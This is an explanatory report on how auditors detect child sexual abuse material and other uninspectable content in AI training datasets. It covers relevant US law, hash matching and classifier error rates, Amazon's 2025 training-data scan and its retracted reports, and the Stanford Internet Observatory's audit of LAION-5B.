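# Auditing training datasets whose contents auditors cannot lawfully or safely inspect

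## Why some training data cannot be inspected, and what an auditor can measure instead

Training data is the text, images, code or other material from which an AI model learns. Developers of large models scrape much of it from the internet, often with little cleaning, and a single dataset may contain billions of items. An auditor checks whether a dataset contains, for example, material that would make the trained model dangerous or that is illegal to possess. Auditors ordinarily inspect a sample of items and count those with such material.

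Auditors cannot lawfully or safely inspect some kinds of training data. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime, classified weapons data is closed to anyone without a clearance, and a well-organised collection of hazardous biology or working attack code would itself be dangerous. Developers and researchers still have to search for such material, remove it and report what may remain. The indirect methods they use all produce errors, and much of the work is measuring those errors without looking at the material.

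### Criminal law

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Section 2252 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a federal crime to knowingly possess such material, even a single image, or to knowingly access it with intent to view it. A first offence carries up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the image shows a child who is under twelve or has not reached puberty. Receiving or distributing the material carries five to twenty years. The ban on receiving and distributing matters for auditing because researchers in most fields compare their methods by sharing a test set.

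The section has no exception for research. Its one defence to a possession charge covers a person who had fewer than three items, promptly and in good faith destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, and let nobody else see them. Congress added this defence in 1998, when it cut the number of images needed for an offence from three to one, according to *Sexual Exploitation of Child*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The defence suits someone who finds an image by accident, but it does not cover an auditor who sets out to find a thousand images and has to keep them to test a tool.

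Storing the files in a form that nobody can view, such as a zip archive, does not avoid the legal problem either. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute and MIT, cites US Justice Department guidance that data counts as an image if it can be converted into one. Even searching for the material to delete it raises legal problems, as FedScoop, a news site on US government technology, reported in *Child sexual abuse material found on popular dataset*.

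The word "knowingly" protects a developer who does not know what a scrape has collected. An audit can provide that knowledge, which for many companies triggers a duty to report. Under Section 2258A, *Reporting requirements of providers*, a company that runs an online communication or computing service must report apparent CSAM as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of it. The report goes to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting hotline. The section does not require the company to search or scan for the material.

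In 2024 Congress strengthened the reporting duty with the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act*. The Act raised the maximum fine for the largest providers' first knowing and willful failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000, and extended the time a provider must preserve the contents of a report from 90 days to a year.

So a US company does not have to look for CSAM in its training data, but it takes on obligations if it looks and finds some. There is little evidence that this deters screening. A background note from Senator Cornyn's office says many companies do not screen their training data because of the size of the datasets and the computing power needed. In July 2025, Cornyn and Senator Kim introduced the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write a voluntary framework for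 finding, removing and reporting CSAM in scraped datasets. The bill would protect developers who followed the framework from lawsuits over that work.

The prohibition is stricter for some groups than for others, according to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection nonprofit Thorn. Reporting hotlines and law enforcement may hold CSAM and train detection tools on it. With narrow exceptions, AI developers may do neither, but they can obtain digital fingerprints of known images. The general public cannot obtain the fingerprints, and an academic auditor without a partner among these organisations starts with the same restrictions.

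### Secrecy and danger

The obstacle with nuclear weapons is secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US government treats information about their design and manufacture as secret from the moment it exists, unless officials decide to release it. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it, so an outside auditor cannot check a scraped dataset for it by comparing the dataset with the secret documents.

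Using cleared experts solves only part of this problem, because their answers are sensitive too. The internet has many amateur accounts of how a bomb works, some right and some wrong. If an expert marks the passages that should be removed, anyone who sees the marks learns which accounts are right.

The law often allows an auditor to hold hazardous biology data and attack code, but a collection of either could help an attacker who steals it. Kale and colleagues note that examples of malicious software are legal to develop and to train on, and that leading laboratories actively build such collections. Facts about a pathogen scattered across ten thousand papers are less useful to an attacker than the same facts in one folder, sorted and labelled as dangerous by an expert. An auditor would want such a folder to test a filter. If the folder holds working attack code, anyone who steals it can use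 the code too.

Inspecting a dataset can also harm the reviewer. Kale and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress among the effects of exposure to abuse images. Their companion summary, *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, mentions review tools that blur images to soften the exposure, but says the effectiveness of such features still needs to be studied. Even a hotline with full legal authority to view the images therefore has reason to view as little as possible.

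### Four methods

*Hash matching* lets an auditor find known illegal images in a dataset without viewing them. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. A body with legal authority to view abuse images confirms that an image is illegal and adds its hash to a list. The auditor then computes the hash of every item in the dataset and looks for matches. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy, while a perceptual hash, which depends on how the image looks, still matches after small changes such as resizing. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes a search of this kind that found hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset covering billions of web images. Hash matching cannot find images that no reviewer has yet confirmed, including all newly made material.

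*Classifier screening* can detect new material. A classifier is a model that scores how likely each item is to belong to a category, and the auditor flags every item that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hazardous items but also flags more harmless ones. Unless the classifier separates the two groups perfectly, any threshold will miss some hazardous items, flag some harmless ones, or both.

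*Review by an authorised third party* means sending suspect items, or the means of finding them, to someone with legal permission or clearance to look at them. In the LAION-5B case, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. This method comes closest to establishing what an item is, but it is slow, and everyone else has to trust the reviewer's judgment.

In *statistical sampling*, an auditor uses a random selection of items to estimate how common the material is in the whole dataset, with a margin of uncertainty. This is particularly useful for items that a filter has passed as clean, because it gives some idea of what the filter missed. But a qualified person still has to examine the sample, and when the material is very rare the sample has to be enormous.

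### The error measures

Suppose a dataset holds a billion items and one in a million of them is hazardous. That share is the *prevalence*, and it comes to 1,000 items. An auditor runs a classifier that flags 94% of the hazardous items, which is its *recall*. It also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, which is its false positive rate. The counts are these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
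| Hazardous | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 999,999 | 998,999,001 | 999,999,000 |
| Total | 1,000,939 | 998,999,061 | 1,000,000,000 |

The 60 hazardous items that are not flagged are the *residual*. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are hazardous, here 940 out of 1,000,939, or about 0.09%. A reviewer would have to open more than a thousand flagged items, on average, to find one that is hazardous. The *elusion rate* is the share of unflagged items that are hazardous, here 60 out of 998,999,061, or about six in a hundred million.

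The low precision comes from the rarity of the material much more than from any weakness in the classifier. Write p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

When p is one in a million, harmless items so outnumber hazardous ones that even a small f can produce far more false flags than correct ones. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to slightly less than one in a million. Overall accuracy is useless here because a program that flagged nothing would score 99.9999%, higher than the classifier's 99.9%.

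How much the low precision matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged items. A developer who only wants a cleaner dataset can delete all 1,000,939 and lose 0.1% of the data, which does little harm unless the deleted items share something the model needs. If the developer wants to report what it found, someone authorized to view the material has to review all the flagged items, because a flag that is wrong more than 99.9% of the time is very weak evidence. At ten seconds an item, that review would take around 2,800 hours.

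The elusion rate can also mislead. It is six in a hundred million mainly because hazardous items were already scarce, at one in a million before any screening. A sample of ordinary size could not confirm the figure either. If a reviewer opened 10,000 unflagged items at random, the chance of finding even one of the 60 missed items would be about 0.06%, so the auditor should expect to find nothing whether the classifier works well or badly.

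### The missing ground truth

The example assumed that the dataset held 1,000 hazardous items and that the classifier caught 94% of them. A real auditor knows neither number. Suppose the dataset instead holds 10,000 hazardous items and the classifier catches only 9.4% of them. It still flags 940 hazardous items, and the total number of flags falls by only nine, to 1,000,930. Even an authorised reviewer who checked every flagged item would find the same 940. But the classifier now misses 9,060 hazardous items instead of 60, and the auditor cannot tell from the flagged items which situation is real.

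To tell them apart, the auditor needs to measure recall independently, usually by running the classifier on a labelled set. This is a collection in which people have already marked which items are hazardous. For CSAM, such a set consists of images that the auditor may not possess. Kale and colleagues report that no standard evaluation datasets exist, and that even organisations with lawful access have no public benchmark for their tools.

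Thorn makes software that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that when one of Thorn's models performs worse than expected, its engineers cannot look at the images the model got wrong. They wait for feedback from partners who have authority to store and review CSAM. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said that this limits how fast they can work.

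Even a partner's large collection may not represent the dataset being audited. A hotline's archive contains what people reported or investigators seized, while a web scrape may contain older material, more AI-generated images, or images from places the hotline hears little about. A classifier that catches 94% of the archive may therefore catch considerably less of what is in the dataset. Recall measured on the archive applies to the dataset only to the extent that the two collections are similar.

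The labels can also be uncertain. Mai and colleagues explain that English law covers cartoons and other non-realistic images of children, while US federal law on wholly synthetic images depends partly on whether they are obscene, which is a judgement about context that no one can make from the image alone. The prevalence of illegal images in a dataset can therefore differ between the two jurisdictions even when every label is correct.

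Many researchers use a *proxy*, a lawful substitute for the real material. For CSAM, they use adult nudity or ordinary pictures of children. Mai and colleagues treat it as an open question which proxies, if any, support valid conclusions about real material, and they warn that researchers who use them may overstate their results or miss important failures. The only direct check is to repeat the test on real material, which requires an organisation with permission to hold it. The US has no such exemption for testing whether AI systems can produce CSAM, and the defence that Parliament created in 2026 for authorised testers in England and Wales was not yet in operation when Mai and colleagues wrote.

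## Amazon's hash scan of its training data

In 2025 Amazon used hash matching to check billions of pieces of web content before training its AI models on them. The scan found 1,098,047 apparent matches with known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Amazon removed them all from the data and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers at Amazon later found that 99.6% of the matches were not CSAM, according to the company's transparency page for the year. Errors on this scale are possible because a perceptual hash match depends on how similar two hashes are, and someone has to choose the threshold.

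### How a program computes and compares hashes

Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology*, a guide from the UK communications regulator, sorts these hashes into two groups. Some divide an image into blocks and measure the brightness or edges in each. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the usual tool for finding CSAM, works this way. Others describe the whole image as a set of waves, as Meta's PDQ does. Microsoft has never published the full PhotoDNA algorithm, but Meta released PDQ's code in 2019, so PDQ is easier to explain. The documentation of an open version, pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), lists five steps:

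1. Shrink the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. Convert it to shades of grey.
3. Blur it and shrink it again, to 64 by 64, so that fine detail disappears.
4. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture. Keep the strengths of 256 of the broadest patterns.
5. Find the median of those 256 numbers. Write 1 for each number above the median and 0 for each of the others.

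The result is a string of 256 bits. Saving a photo in another format changes the file completely but hardly affects the broad pattern of light and dark, so few bits change. To compare two images, a program counts the positions at which their hashes differ. This count is called the Hamming distance. For example, the short strings 10110010 and 10011010 differ in two places. Two unrelated images should differ by chance in about half their bits, or about 128. Meta recommends treating two images as a match when the distance is 31 or less.

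PDQ also gives each image a quality score from 0 to 100, because nearly featureless pictures produce unreliable hashes. Meta recommends discarding the hashes of images that score below 50. An auditor who follows that advice avoids some false matches but leaves those images unchecked.

### What a looser threshold does

McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, measured PDQ distances for about 50 million random pairs drawn from a million Flickr photos. The average was 128 bits, with a standard deviation of about 8. They also altered 250,000 of the photos and compared each copy with its original. Heavily compressed copies differed by 2 bits on average, but lightly cropped copies differed by 83, with a standard deviation of 14.

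These figures allow a rough calculation of what each threshold would do. Suppose an auditor compares a billion harmless images with a list of 12 million hashes, and that distances follow a bell curve for both unrelated images and cropped copies:

| Threshold | Cropped copies missed | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | over 99.9% | none expected |
| 60 | 95% | about 1 |
| 70 | 82% | about 10,000 |
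| 80 | 59% | about 31 million |
| 90 | 32% | nearly all |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 70 bits catches another eighth of the cropped copies and adds about 10,000 false matches. Raising it from 70 to 80 catches almost another quarter but adds about 31 million false matches.

False matches also grow with the length of the list, because each image has more chances to match by accident. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) say in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that a service holding millions of fingerprints needs a false-match rate of one in ten million comparisons or lower. With a list of 12 million, that rate would still produce more than one false match per image scanned, on average. At the same rate, the best image fingerprint they tested, a newer kind that uses neural networks, detected 75.5% of altered copies.

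The table underestimates false matches because it relies on a bell curve. For 50 million random pairs, the curve predicts no distance below about 80 bits, yet McKeown and Buchanan found a pair only 10 bits apart. Some close pairs may be near-duplicates, since the researchers had removed only exact copies from the collection. But pictures that merely share a layout can also produce similar hashes. *MONET* (2026), which presents a large image dataset for AI training, describes removing duplicates with pHash, an older and shorter relative of PDQ. It reports unrelated pictures whose hashes differed by a single bit, including striped patterns, small objects on plain backgrounds and products on white, all of which are common on the web.

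### Published error rates

The best public test of PDQ on real abuse images is *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University. It used 225,887 images that police had already reviewed in ten investigations. The researchers altered each image and checked whether PDQ still matched it to the original at a threshold of 30. (A threshold of 31 would give the same result, because distances between normal PDQ hashes are always even.) PDQ matched 99.96% of the copies saved in a different file format. It missed just over half of the copies carrying a large opaque logo, and it did poorly on cropped and rotated copies.

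There is less evidence about PhotoDNA because Microsoft restricts access to the software. In *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, Steinebach (2024) inferred from public information that it shrinks an image to 26 by 26 grey pixels, divides it into 36 overlapping blocks, and measures the edges in each block in four directions, which gives 144 numbers. Software compares two images by the distance between their lists of numbers, on a different scale from PDQ's. Steinebach, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, knew of no official threshold for declaring a match. In a test on 2,000 photos of cheerleaders in similar poses, a threshold of 50 caught 48% of copies saved with mild compression, 75 caught 76%, and 100 caught 91%.

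In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, two cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium, measured both kinds of error at the looser thresholds that earlier researchers had recommended. They ran a leaked version of PhotoDNA on 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces. They say their discussions with Microsoft confirmed that the results are accurate for the version now in use.

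| | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs missed | 24.1% | 17.8% |
| False matches found | 1 | 32 |
| Images in a false match | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| Projected share for 100 million images | 0.51% | 16.1% |

These rates may not apply to abuse images. The photos are mostly frontal portraits, which resemble one another more than most photos do, and an equally large set of photos without people produced no false matches. The pairs that PhotoDNA was supposed to match included separate shots of a person in almost the same pose, which may have raised the miss rate. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold CSAM to help them test on real material, but had received no positive reply when they submitted the paper.

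Some sources give much lower error rates. In 2023 the European Commission put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the number to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA, and found no explanation there of how he arrived at it. The same number appears in a list of requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed. Steinebach mentions an even lower figure from NCMEC, less than one in a trillion, for which there are also no published details.

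Part of the disagreement may arise because some error rates are per comparison and others are per image. The celebrity photos form about 20.5 billion pairs, so a single false match at threshold 150 is a rate of one in 20.5 billion comparisons, fairly close to one in 50 billion. But the 2008 requirement concerned the chance of misclassifying an image. If an auditor compared each image with 12 million others at one error per 20.5 billion comparisons, about one image in 1,700 would produce a false match. A rate based on a single match is very uncertain, but an auditor reading any published error rate needs to know whether it is per comparison or per image.

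### What Amazon found

Bloomberg revealed how Amazon scanned its training data in a January 2026 investigation, which The Star republished as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. Amazon told Bloomberg that an automatic tool had compared the data with a database of known images of real victims. The company said it had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold", so it expected a high percentage of false positives. Neither the article nor Amazon's transparency page specifies the hash function, the database or the threshold.

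Several different counts of Amazon's reports are in print. Some come from a letter by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, which draws partly on earlier coverage in the *New York Times*. The counts are compatible, but they cover different periods and different parts of the company:

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 64,195 | All reports by Amazon and its subsidiaries in 2024 | The Star |
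| 30,759 | Reports by Amazon AI Services in 2024 | Pfefferkorn |
| 380,000 | Amazon's AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 | Pfefferkorn |
| 1,120,171 | All reports by Amazon and its subsidiaries in 2025 | Amazon |
| 1,098,047 | The part of the 2025 total that came from training data | Amazon |
| 4,376 | Training-data matches that reviewers confirmed as CSAM | Amazon |
| 26,500 | Confirmed reports from all Amazon businesses in 2025 | Amazon |

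After the review, Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 training-data reports. NCMEC's published statistics attribute about 1.1 million reports to Amazon AI Services, a count that includes the retracted reports.

The scan's precision was therefore 0.4%, or about one correct match in 250. As in the earlier worked example, precision was low mostly because abuse images were rare. Out of billions of items, Amazon falsely flagged at most about one harmless item in a thousand, but it confirmed no more than a few abuse images per million.

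The loose threshold did little harm to the dataset, removing about a million of its billions of items, but it was a poor basis for reports. Amazon's photo storage service already had human reviewers check each hash match from its Thorn software, and the service reported 21,437 images in 2025. Amazon could have done the same with its training data, deleting every match immediately and reporting only those that reviewers confirmed. The review would have taken about 3,000 hours at ten seconds an item, and Amazon did eventually carry it out. The company says it changed its detection system in 2026 to produce far fewer false positives.

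Amazon chose the loose threshold to avoid missing anything, but it has not published an estimate of what the scan missed. It also has not published how close each of the 4,376 confirmed images was to a hash on the list, which could provide a clue. If nearly all of them were very close and hardly any were near the threshold, loosening the threshold further would probably have found few more. If many were near the threshold, other altered copies probably lay just beyond it.

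### Reports that nobody could act on

NCMEC complained that Amazon's reports were useless to investigators. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, NCMEC's reporting system, told Bloomberg that they contained almost nothing about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. Without a source, NCMEC could not ask a website to take an image down, and police could not look for an offender or a child in danger. NCMEC later told Pfefferkorn that the reports did not include the file or its hash. NCMEC therefore could not check the matches itself, and it said it had learned of the false positives only that January.

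Amazon replied that because of how it had obtained the data, "we don't have the data that comprises an actionable report". A spokesperson said that scans of training data could not provide the same detail as consumer services, where a report can identify an account. Amazon did not explain how it had obtained the data, and the law does not require it to supply this information.

Amazon's reply is less convincing because, after the review, it gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images, so it could trace at least those. According to McNulty, other companies had also included useful details in their reports. McNulty said in January that these companies had made only "a handful of reports" from training data, but in March NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) put the number at more than 12,000, which is small only compared with Amazon's 1.1 million. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*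 says that Amazon's reporting improved significantly in early 2026.

An auditor who scans a web scrape should keep each item's web address with it. Without the addresses, a developer can still clean the dataset, but it can't help anyone remove the original images from the web.

### How the public misread the figures

Amazon's reports had caused a false alarm before these details became public. In July 2025 the *New York Times* published NCMEC's count of AI-related reports, which had risen from 67,000 in all of 2024 to 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Its headline was that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, about 78%, and none of Amazon's reports concerned an AI-generated image.

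The confusion began with the CyberTipline form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Under NCMEC's technical instructions, ticking the box meant that a file was believed to contain AI-generated content, but companies also ticked it for known images in training data, for text prompts and for users who uploaded abuse images to an AI tool. The form has a free-text field where a company can explain what it found, but Amazon's reports included almost no detail.

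The mistake lasted six months. The *Times* issued a correction after a day, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, but only to add that the total also included attempts to create AI material. NCMEC wrote of an "alarming increase" without explaining what the reports contained. Pfefferkorn writes that the press release for a Senate bill on keeping CSAM out of AI models cited the *Times* article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading.

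Bloomberg's investigation corrected the error, but some responses to it introduced another. Pfefferkorn's letter and the Techdirt article described the material Amazon reported as known CSAM because the tool had matched it to a list of known images. Both mentioned Amazon's admission about false positives, Pfefferkorn in an update a day or so later. But nobody outside the company could tell how many of the matches were real until Amazon published its review, which confirmed 4,376 matches for the entire year.

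Pfefferkorn also concluded that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". The full-year figures only partly support this. In NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the categories that exclude Amazon add up to at least 330,000 reports, about five times the total for 2024, though this is a much smaller increase than the headlines suggested. More than 7,000 of these reports concerned people who had made or possessed AI-generated CSAM, and more than 145,000 concerned people who had used AI to alter abuse images. Another 133,000 did not contain enough information for NCMEC to tell what role AI had played.

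The number from Amazon's scan was a count of unreviewed matches, but people took it first for a count of AI-generated images and then for a count of known abuse images. A sentence in each report saying that the matches were unreviewed would have prevented most of the confusion. Anyone who publishes such audit results should state whether the count refers to matches or confirmed images, how loose the matching threshold was, and where the items came from. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it is working on a more detailed form, but that its statistics will still depend on what companies choose to enter.

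### Images that nobody has confirmed

Better thresholds and clearer reports would not help detect images missing from the hash list. NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. At the end of 2025, that list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies were using it. The reviews make the list trustworthy, but they take time and can begin only after someone has found the image and sent it in.

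A photo of recent abuse may circulate for months before its hash reaches an auditor, and a photo that nobody reports will never be on the list. Because the list keeps growing, a dataset that passes a scan in January may fail in June. A scan with no matches shows only that the dataset held no close copy of any image on the list that day.

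## The Stanford audit of LAION-5B

In late 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public dataset behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion, for CSAM. The team had a list of 5.85 billion web links, whereas Amazon held its own training files and could hash every one. The Stanford team could not lawfully look at the images it was searching for and had time to check only a small part of the list. It found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside reviewers confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

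David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, ran the audit using a combination of perceptual hashes, cryptographic hashes, a search for similar images, and classifiers (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). He explained how these methods worked together in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

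### A dataset made of links

LAION is a German nonprofit that makes free datasets and software for AI research. To build LAION-5B, it collected image addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with each image's alt text, the description a page provides for people who cannot see the picture. It then downloaded the images and compared them with their alt text using CLIP, an OpenAI model. CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives a picture and a fitting caption similar embeddings. LAION discarded the pairs whose embeddings were too different, which cut about 50 billion pairs to just under 6 billion, as Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B*.

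LAION published links to the images, not the images themselves. Along with the link, each entry in the dataset has a caption, the image's dimensions and a few scores, including one from 0 to 1 for how likely the image is to be sexually explicit. To train a model, a developer runs a program that downloads the images from their original websites. The images the developer gets depend on the download date, because websites delete some images and replace others.

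The classifier classed 3% of the images as explicit. LAION kept them and let users decide whether to filter them out. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that automatic filters were "far from perfect" and that harmful images were likely to get through.

### LAION's original filter

LAION did try to remove illegal images as it collected the data. When the audit came out, LAION (2023) pointed to a filter that Schuhmann (2021) had set out in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, the announcement of a smaller predecessor. The filter had two stages:

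1. A program compared each image's embedding with the embeddings of a list of category names, some ordinary and some sexual. If the two closest categories were both sexual, it tagged the image as explicit. If only one was, it tagged the image as unsure.
2. Among the images with either tag, the program deleted those whose captions contained words related to children. It also deleted those whose embeddings were close to category names related to children.

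An illegal image could therefore go undetected if the first stage misclassified it as harmless, so that it never reached the second stage, or if the second stage failed to detect that it showed a child.

LAION's own test suggests that the first stage was weak. People labelled 3,456 images from the smaller dataset and found 12 that were explicit. The tagger had caught four of these and wrongly flagged 73 harmless images. Its recall was 33% and its precision 5%, although with only 12 explicit images the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%. Schuhmann wrote that these errors didn't matter because explicit images were rare, at under 1%. That is a fair view of legal pornography in a research dataset, but 1% of 400 million images is four million, and possessing even one illegal image is a crime.

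Thiel thought the second stage was badly designed too. He told Hendrix that some of its keywords were legal terms, which people who post abuse images do not use in captions. CLIP also handles such terms poorly, because it was trained on the text that web pages use to describe pictures. In his view, LAION's main mistake was failing to consult a child protection organisation, which could have helped it remove "100% of all known samples" during the crawl. That figure is too optimistic, because even perceptual hashes miss many cropped copies, but a hash check would have caught exact and lightly altered copies of images on the organisation's list.

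### Choosing which links to check

The audit began with a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher. On Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, Champandard had found an entry whose caption appeared to describe child abuse. Champandard also noticed that somebody had reported a similar entry in August 2022, and that a LAION engineer had replied only seven months later, by which time the link was dead. Thiel's team checked the sample it had received and found no known abuse images. Around September 2023, the team set out to search the dataset more systematically.

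The team already had access to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service. A researcher submits an image's web address, and the service fetches the image and checks it against known abuse images. It returns only the result, so nobody at Stanford had to download or view the image.

The drawback was speed. The service allowed five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking every link would take

5,850,000,000 ÷ 5 = 1.17 billion seconds, or about 37 years.

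Checking even the 3% of links that LAION's classifier had scored as explicit, about 175 million, would take more than a year. The team checked hundreds of thousands of links. It started with those that had the highest explicit scores and also used caption keywords to find suspicious entries.

The audit searched only images with high explicit scores, so it could not show on its own whether this was a good place to look. Better evidence came in 2024, when LAION compared exact hashes from the whole dataset with lists of known abuse images. LAION (2024) reported that the great majority of matches had very high explicit scores. The targeting therefore seems to have been sound, at least for images already on a list. It was not perfect, though. LAION mentions in its log 92 images from Thiel's findings that scored below the level it elsewhere describes as the minimum for any match.

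The scores also help explain how the original filter failed. LAION's later classifier used the same kind of CLIP embedding and identified these images as explicit, so the embeddings evidently held enough information to do that. Either the cruder tagging of 2021 did not use that information, or the filter identified the images as explicit but failed to recognise a child in them.

When PhotoDNA reported a match, the team sent the image's URL to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose analysts are allowed to view such images. The analysts rejected any false matches, sorted the rest by type of abuse, and set aside pictures in which they could not judge the person's age. These checks made the count more reliable and supplied the starting points for the next search.

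### Searching outward from confirmed images

A confirmed abuse image can lead to others because people often post such images in series, and because copies of one image appear on many sites. To find them, the team used the embeddings that LAION had published with the dataset. If two images have embeddings *a* and *b*, a program can measure their similarity as

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of the two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A nearest-neighbour search returns the entries most similar to a given image. Unlike PhotoDNA, which looks for copies of the same picture, this search finds pictures of similar things, even if their layouts differ completely. It doesn't need an entry's original image or a working link to it, and it runs fast enough to cover billions of entries.

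The search depends on good starting images. Thiel gave the example of a toaster photo that PhotoDNA had matched by mistake. Its nearest neighbours would be more toasters, and the team would waste thousands of queries on them.

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the results for one segment of the dataset's multilingual part:

| Stage | Entries |
|---|---|
| PhotoDNA matches in the first pass | 27 |
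| Nearest neighbours of those matches | 2,773 |
| Neighbours whose links still worked | 1,954 |
| Further PhotoDNA matches among them | 88 |
| Different images among the 88 | 43 |

The second search raised the number of matches from 27 to 115. About one working link in 22 led to a known abuse image, a high yield for a dataset where such images are perhaps one in a million or rarer. The table also shows that some images appeared up to eight times, so the number of entries is well above the number of different images.

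This step could only identify images already on a hash list, because the auditors used PhotoDNA both to find the starting images and to check their neighbours. If no image in a series was on any list, the search could not have started from that series, and PhotoDNA would not have flagged any of its images even if the search had reached them by chance.

### Exact hashes and a classifier

NCMEC gave the team access to its list of cryptographic hashes. LAION had computed such hashes for its images in early 2023 so that developers could detect whether someone had taken over an expired website and replaced its pictures to corrupt models trained on them. Comparing LAION's hashes with NCMEC's required no downloads and no queries to PhotoDNA, so the team could search far more of the dataset, including images whose links had since died. Thiel called this "not the most desirable way to do it" because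 such hashes miss any altered copy.

For candidates that matched nothing, the team used a classifier from Thorn, the only tool in the audit designed to recognise images that no hotline had seen. They ran it in a temporary cloud environment and sent the addresses of the highest-scoring images to the Canadian Centre. The Centre's confirmation mattered most for these images, because a high score is much weaker evidence than a hash match.

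This step also brought the team closest to the material. Thiel told Hendrix that the team had only fingerprinted the images, but a classifier has to process the picture itself. No one at Stanford viewed the material, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory, but a program the team controlled must have handled some of it, if only briefly.

### Why the count is a lower bound

Of the 3,226 suspected entries, 2,218 had no outside confirmation. Some of these may have been false alarms, but others may have been abuse images that the Canadian Centre could not open or could not classify because the person's age was unclear. The figure of 1,008 is therefore the safer minimum. Thiel called even the larger number "inherently a significant undercount", and gave four reasons:

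- hash lists do not include every abuse image;
- many links no longer worked;
- the team did not have LAION's original downloads;
- the explicit-content scores that guided the search were not very accurate.

About 30% of the links that the team checked were dead. If abuse images were as common behind dead links as behind working ones, the searches that relied on working links found only 70% of what they would have found with every link intact. The full number would then be about 1.4 times the number found (1 ÷ 0.7). The searches probably missed more than this, because hotlines work to get abuse images taken down, which makes links to them more likely to be dead than links to ordinary images.

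Thiel told Hendrix that the total might be 30% to 50% higher because of dead links, but that his "gut feeling" was two to five times what the team had found. He offered no calculation and did not say whether he meant a multiple of the 1,008 confirmed entries, which would give about 2,000 to 5,000, or of all 3,226, which would give about 6,500 to 16,000.

The total also depends on when the images are downloaded, because links go dead over time. A developer who downloaded LAION-5B in 2022 may well have received abuse images that had disappeared by the time of the audit, while one who downloaded it in 2024 would probably have received fewer. The audit counted what was still detectable in late 2023, and nobody can now reconstruct the contents of earlier downloads without access to one.

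None of these figures gives the prevalence of CSAM in the dataset. LAION describes the 1,008 entries as 0.000017% of the full dataset. The arithmetic is correct, but the share is too low because it treats every unchecked link as harmless, and most of the 5.85 billion links never went through PhotoDNA or the classifier. Calculating the rate only among the checked links makes it far too high, because the team had picked the most suspicious ones. If PhotoDNA had checked 500,000 links and matched 2,000, for example, the same rate across the whole dataset would mean 23 million abuse images, which nobody believes. Estimating prevalence would have required a random sample.

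### Removing links without publishing them

The Stanford team reported the addresses to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre, which could ask websites to remove the images. Some of the images were on mainstream social media platforms that already scan for known CSAM. Thiel suspected that these platforms scanned images only at upload, which would miss images uploaded before scanning began and those whose hashes were added to the list later. He recommended that platforms scan the images they already host.

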